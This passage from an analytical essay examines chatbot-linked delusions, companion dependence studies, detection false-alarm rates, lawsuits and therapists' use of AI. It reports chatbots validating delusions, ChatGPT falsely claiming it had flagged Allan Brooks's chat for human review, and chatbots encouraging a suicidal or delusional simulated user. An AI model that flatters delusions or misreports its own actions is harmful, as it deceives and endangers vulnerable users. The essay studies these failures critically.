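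Another experiment casts some doubt on the idea that AI companions are unusually habit-forming. In a 21-day trial that *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises, researchers assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. That makes the comparison with drug addiction in Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025) seem exaggerated for the average person. The result is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion themselves, who are the most likely to get into trouble.

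### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and personas they create themselves, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later.

Those who used the chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them. They also went on to use them more for companionship and confide in them more, whatever their original reason for joining. But 108 of the 439 people surveyed, about a quarter, had stopped using Character.AI by the second survey.

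Greater use at the second survey went with lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues think this is mainly because chatbots take the place of time with other people. In their model, a user one standard deviation above the average in intensity of use spent 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with people in person. Each standard deviation of time with people went with wellbeing about 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human company:

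0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02

This effect is very small. The part of the link that human company does not explain was about three times as large, at 0.06. That estimate was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance, but it could also mean that human company explains only a minor part of the link.

The order of events is uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured wellbeing. A woman whose friends had moved away might have turned to Character.AI because she was already lonely. Early use had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. 63% of the original participants didn't take the second survey, many because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who did take it had been less happy and used chatbots less intensively at the start. The researchers corrected for this statistically,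 but they accept that such corrections can't remove all the bias.

The study is still useful because of its length and its focus on people who chose companions for themselves. It gives reason to watch for a shrinking social life, which a relative can notice more easily than a score on a dependence scale.

### People with nobody else to talk to

Warnings about dependence can overlook what the user would otherwise have. A chatbot can't displace time with friends for someone who has none, or therapy for someone who can't get it. In England, 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment, compared with 2,059 for planned physical care, according to NHS figures cited by the Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge. The UK Council for Psychotherapy has argued that governments should invest in public AI companions to relieve the pressure. A clinician told Lawrence Rubin that the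 obstacle in the United States is often money, because treatment is expensive and insurers can refuse to pay for it.

There is some evidence that companions help. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, mention short-term reductions in loneliness and better mood among the possible benefits, alongside reports of dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots may help prevent suicide. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) says that companions might improve some users' relationships with other people. A shy person could, for instance, rehearse a difficult conversation before having it.

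But companions may also serve isolated people worst. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, personal conversations further reduced socialising among participants who already saw little of other people. SmarterArticles' blog post *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, also led by Zhang. In that study, the users who confided most in their chatbots had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. The post treats this as proof that confiding in a machine does harm, but it could equally be that the unhappiest people have the most to confide and nobody else to tell.

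For an isolated person, the useful comparison is between a chatbot and nothing, and neither the MIT and OpenAI trial nor the Character.AI study made that comparison. Until someone does, it seems unreasonable to tell a housebound widow to give up her chatbot because heavy users are, on average, lonelier. It would be more sensible to ask whether she still answers her daughter's calls.

Eliot sees benefits as well as risks in using AI for mental health, but that general view doesn't settle what a lonely person should do about a companion they have come to need. His phrase "for some people" doesn't specify who is at risk, and researchers can't yet say either. Zhang and colleagues list loneliness, social support, attachment style and earlier mental health as factors that might determine whether a companion adds to someone's relationships or replaces them, but they leave the question to future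 studies.

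## What Eliot asks of AI makers and therapists

Eliot wants AI makers to use conversations to identify users at risk. In his Forbes column of 17 January 2026, he writes that developers must advance AI "so that it doesn't stir AI psychosis", and that the systems should detect when the condition seems to be arising, with "reasonable means of alerting appropriately". In another Forbes column, he discusses how an LLM might detect "mental fragility" in users who are prone to believing AI obsessively. Psychiatric Times (2025) had already made the same complaint more harshly, accusing the companies of having no safeguards to identify the most vulnerable patients and of not reporting harms openly.

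Eliot leaves the hardest part of the proposal open. He doesn't say how strong the suspicion should be before an alert is sent, or whether an appropriate alert is a message to the user, a call to a spouse or a report to the police. As an example, he writes that OpenAI has been adjusting ChatGPT to report suspected cases to a team of internal specialists, and that it will soon put users in contact with therapists from a network it has selected.

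OpenAI's own account from the previous August was more modest. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that human reviewers look at conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm someone else, and that they may tell the police about an imminent threat. The company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons, and mentioned no human review of suspected psychosis. It was only "exploring" a network of therapists. eMHIC's *OpenAI’s Curated Therapist Network Set to Accelerate Global Demand* also describes the network as an announced plan. If Eliot was relying on OpenAI's post, he presented an idea as a service that was about to open.

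### How many users show signs

OpenAI published its first estimates of the problem on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The estimates are percentages of weekly ChatGPT users, which Platformer converted into numbers of people using a total of 800 million weekly users. For example, 0.07% is 560,000 people.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
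|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count them twice.

These figures show how many people an effective safeguard might reach. They can't be used to count the people ChatGPT has harmed, since some users would show signs of psychosis without it.

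OpenAI's figures are also hard to check. According to Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), OpenAI has not disclosed how it detects these conversations, and even members of its expert council on wellbeing don't know how it arrived at the psychosis figure. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly because the conversations are rare.

### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

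The rarity of psychosis and mania is an even bigger problem for the alerts Eliot wants. Suppose 700 of a million users (0.07%) really are showing signs of either, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. That would be very good accuracy for judging someone's mind from their typing.

True alarms: 700 × 0.90 = 630

False alarms: 999,300 × 0.01 = 9,993

Only about 6% of flagged users are ill. For 800 million users, the same detector would flag about 8.5 million people a week. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, OpenAI would need some 35,000 full-time reviewers.

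If a stricter detector wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 10,000 and still caught 630 of the 700, about 86% of its alarms would be correct. But a stricter detector usually misses more of the people who are ill. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off, saying it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the dangerous conversations. Eliot's proposal makes the trade-off worse because he wants AI to notice psychosis as it arises, when someone with a growing delusion about physics may write much like someone who has just become interested in the subject.

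Judging a whole conversation over several weeks should be more reliable than judging a single message, but a novelist writing as a paranoid character could still set off the detector every day for months. A detector could also mistake real delusions for fiction. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five chatbots with a simulated user whose delusions grew, and found that Grok often treated disturbing messages as role play without checking whether they were.

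### Allan Brooks's million words

Allan Brooks is the best-documented case for better detection. In May 2025, with ChatGPT's encouragement, he came to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. He had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). He also believed that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. Fortune reports that he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether any of this was real, and it kept reassuring him that it was.

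Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the full transcript with Brooks's permission. It is more than a million words long, longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler ran it through classifiers, programs that label each message for a particular quality. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, OpenAI had developed these classifiers with the MIT Media Lab and published them in March 2025, two months before Brooks's crisis, but had not committed to using them. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's replies as showing "unwavering agreement". Futurism reports that they also labelled more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique.

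These results show that OpenAI had a tool that could have drawn attention to the conversation. But Adler already knew the conversation had gone badly when he applied the tool, so his results don't establish how well it would work as an alarm. If the classifiers also found unwavering agreement in half of all harmless chats, they would be useless for picking out people in danger. Checking this would require running them on a large sample of ordinary conversations.

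The classifiers have an important advantage over the detector Eliot describes because they assessed ChatGPT's behaviour rather than Brooks's mental state. An AI maker doesn't have to decide whether a user is ill, or tell anyone about them, to correct a chatbot that agrees with everything.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it claimed to have marked it for human review as a "high-severity incident". Adler confirmed with OpenAI that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team about the severe psychological effect on him, and a reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He wrote twice more and got no sign that anyone had understood him. Better detection would not have fixed this, because Brooks had already told OpenAI that he was affected.

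Other evidence points to failures after detection. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without intervening, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who can't keep up with millions of messages. More sensitive detection would give such a team more to read.

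When the disturbing conversations began, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### Making the chatbot safer

The evidence of progress is better on Eliot's other demand, that AI should not provoke psychosis in the first place. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on an update to GPT-5 and estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. On a deliberately hard set of more than 1,000 such conversations, OpenAI's automated test rated 92% of the new model's replies as satisfactory, and 27% of the previous version's.

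Those scores come from OpenAI's test of its model against its own rules. When clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, they found 39% fewer undesirable replies, a real but smaller improvement. The clinicians disagreed on roughly a quarter of their ratings. OpenAI reported more of this work in an addendum to GPT-5's system card, which describes the model's safety tests. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models.

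Nicholls's experiment provides some independent support. According to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe and became safer as the simulated user grew more delusional. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions. Grok was the worst, giving encouraging replies in four of five runs when the simulated user raised suicide.

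The contrast matters because OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, the kind in which delusions tend to develop. The newer models show that developers can reduce this weakness. But the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* still advises against relying on chatbots in a crisis, because they don't consistently recognise one or connect the user with suitable help.

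### Privacy and intervention

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. If ChatGPT answers more cautiously, the novelist with the paranoid character loses a few useful replies. If OpenAI calls his wife or the police, it has revealed private writing and suggested that he is mentally ill. With 16 false alarms for every true one, it is easy to defend more cautious answers but not calls to family or police. AI makers should therefore require much stronger evidence to contact anyone else than to change the chatbot's reply.

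A therapist's notes have legal protection that chatbot conversations lack. Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI could have to produce users' most sensitive conversations in a lawsuit, which he called "very screwed up" (Smith, 2025). Bauschard, in *OpenAI Just Told Us How Much They Know About All of US*, objects that OpenAI's estimates reveal how much the company can learn about its users. OpenAI would hold those conversations whether or not it counted them, but a record marking a named person as possibly psychotic would add to the danger, since a husband's lawyer might ask for it in a custody dispute.

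Alerts could also make some delusions worse. According to the Pulitzer Center, Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues see patients who believe that chatbot companies are watching them. A call from OpenAI would confirm that belief. Users who know that ChatGPT reports people may also stop confiding in it. That would undermine one of Eliot's reasons for wanting AI to raise the alarm, that a user may have told nobody else.

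For adults, the best compromise is probably to ask them in advance whom to contact. In August 2025, OpenAI was considering letting users choose a contact whom ChatGPT could reach in severe cases. A woman with bipolar disorder could name her sister while she was well, much as some patients already make crisis plans with their doctors. This wouldn't help people who had never expected to become ill, such as Brooks, so a company would still need a rule for when someone's life is in immediate danger.

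The case for telling someone is stronger for teenagers, but the alerts have to work. In October 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media reported that safeguards in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens were not working as promised, according to Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that the failures included suicide safeguards that didn't alert parents. Parents who rely on these alerts may assume that all is well when they don't receive one.

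### The lawsuits

Eliot expects the courts to force AI makers to act. In his Forbes column of 22 January 2026, he repeats a prediction that all the major AI makers will eventually be "taken to the woodshed" for their weak safeguards. By April, an Observer investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center had identified at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases of death or serious psychiatric harm linked to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. Some suits had been settled and 14 were continuing.

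More lawsuits followed in July. One alleged that ChatGPT had fed the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who killed herself by walking onto a motorway (Dupré, *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, 2026). In another, a California man with bipolar disorder claimed that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking and contributed to a suicide attempt (Carroll, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, 2026). OpenAI responded that its models encourage people to seek help in the real world (Dunya News, *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness*, 2026).

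On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another plaintiff argues instead that ChatGPT broke California law by giving a man unlicensed medical advice about his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026).

These are allegations, and a settlement doesn't establish that a chatbot caused the harm. The uncertainty over whether chatbots cause or amplify delusions will matter in court. A plaintiff's existing illness doesn't automatically defeat the claim, because American courts generally hold a negligent defendant responsible for the harm it causes even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. OpenAI has argued, including in the Raine case, that users who came to harm had broken its terms of service.

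The suits could lead companies that fear paying damages to build better safeguards. But 377 flagged messages are also evidence that a company had a warning, so its lawyers might prefer that it not look for such messages. A clear legal duty to monitor for serious danger would remove the legal advantage of not looking, but users would lose some privacy.

### Can AI treat the people it has harmed?

Eliot's column of 17 January is mainly about whether AI can, paradoxically, help someone out of a condition that Eliot thinks AI brought on. He gives several reasons to consider it. The chatbot may be the only one in a position to detect what is happening. It is available at any hour to a person who already trusts it and may distrust therapists. It may also hold a record of how the false belief developed, which could help undo it.

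Eliot himself raises an objection to the last reason, which is that the person could simply give the therapist access to the conversations. He also acknowledges that the chatbot could make things worse, for instance by telling the user that all is well. He concludes that the idea of AI alone as a cure is "a bit overstretched".

Brooks's experience supports the objection more than the proposal. ChatGPT had all the information Eliot mentions and kept confirming the delusion. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks break free, according to Fortune. Gemini had no long history of agreeing with him. But it isn't reliably better, since Nicholls found that a later version told his simulated user to hide the delusions from a psychiatrist.

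Eliot prefers a "triad" of therapist, AI and client to the traditional therapist-client pair. If a client has developed AI psychosis with one chatbot, the therapist can move them to a different system that the therapist uses with clients and can monitor. This is more sensible than sending the client back to the original chatbot alone, and Nicholls's results suggest that some systems are much safer than others. But a system's safe replies to a simulated user don't show that it can help a patient recover. The editorial *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* accepts that therapy chatbots can help people in distress and cites the Dartmouth trial of Therabot. That trial involved people with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, so its results may not apply to people with psychosis.

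Eliot is less definite about limits on use. In the 17 January column, he says only that a therapist should oversee any decision to keep using AI. Five days later, he warns therapists against telling new clients to stop, because they may carry on and hide it. That is good advice when a client asks ChatGPT about their anxiety, but it is risky when a client is having a psychotic episode. When Jim, the Grok user, was in a psychiatric unit, staff let him keep his devices, and Grok went on answering his increasingly nonsensical questions. In University of Michigan Health's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*, a clinician advises a reasonable middle course of persuading the person to give up the chatbot and calling emergency services if there is a danger of harm.

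Teaching patients how chatbots work is another possible treatment. Eliot comes close to suggesting this in his Forbes column of 22 January, when he says therapists need skills in "epistemic repair and expectation recalibration", though he doesn't explain what either involves. A patient who learns that an LLM tends to agree with its users may trust its praise less. But knowledge is not enough on its own. Ms. A, the patient who believed she could reach her dead brother, already understood how LLMs worked, according to *You’re Not Crazy*.

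MindSite News' *AI Fuels Psychosis. Here’s How Therapists Can Help Clients Protect Themselves* suggests a more practical step, in which therapists help clients write instructions telling the chatbot to watch for signs of delusion and respond to them. The client could delete the instructions when they are most needed, but they are free and the client has agreed to them.

### Asking new clients about AI

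In the 22 January column, Eliot urges therapists to ask every new client about their use of AI, first on the intake form and again in the opening session, because people may leave it out or play it down. If a client has used AI for mental health advice, he wants the therapist to find out what advice they received, how they interpreted and adopted it, how much authority they give it, and how their mental health and behaviour have changed as a result.

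He also describes clients therapists may encounter. One arrives certain of a diagnosis and wants to go straight to treatment. Another has tried a chatbot's version of cognitive behavioural therapy, disliked it, and secretly resists when the therapist suggests doing the therapy properly. A third shows the chatbot everything the therapist does and treats its opinion as neutral. Chatbots readily side with users, so this client may hear mostly criticism of the therapist.

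Jim's case shows what can happen when nobody asks a patient how they have been spending their time. His family called paramedics and took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home each time. His family even encouraged him to use his laptop, because it was the only thing that kept him still. Nobody connected his psychosis with the chatbot for months. Asking him might have revealed the connection in the first week.

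Eliot also recommends asking for transcripts, because clients often misremember what the AI wrote. Having hers helped Ms. A's doctors. But Brooks's transcript would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute, which is more than a year of weekly sessions. A therapist could ask the client to pick out the most important conversations, or use software like Adler's classifiers to find the worst passages. Using the software would mean giving the client's most private material to another program.

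State law limits how far therapists can take the triad. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy, though the ban is slightly narrower than Pirate Wires's word "altogether" suggests. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. An Illinois therapist can therefore follow Eliot's advice to ask about ChatGPT and read the transcripts, but can't move the client to a therapy chatbot, even under supervision. Eliot's triad would fit more easily in Utah, which the same year allowed mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data.
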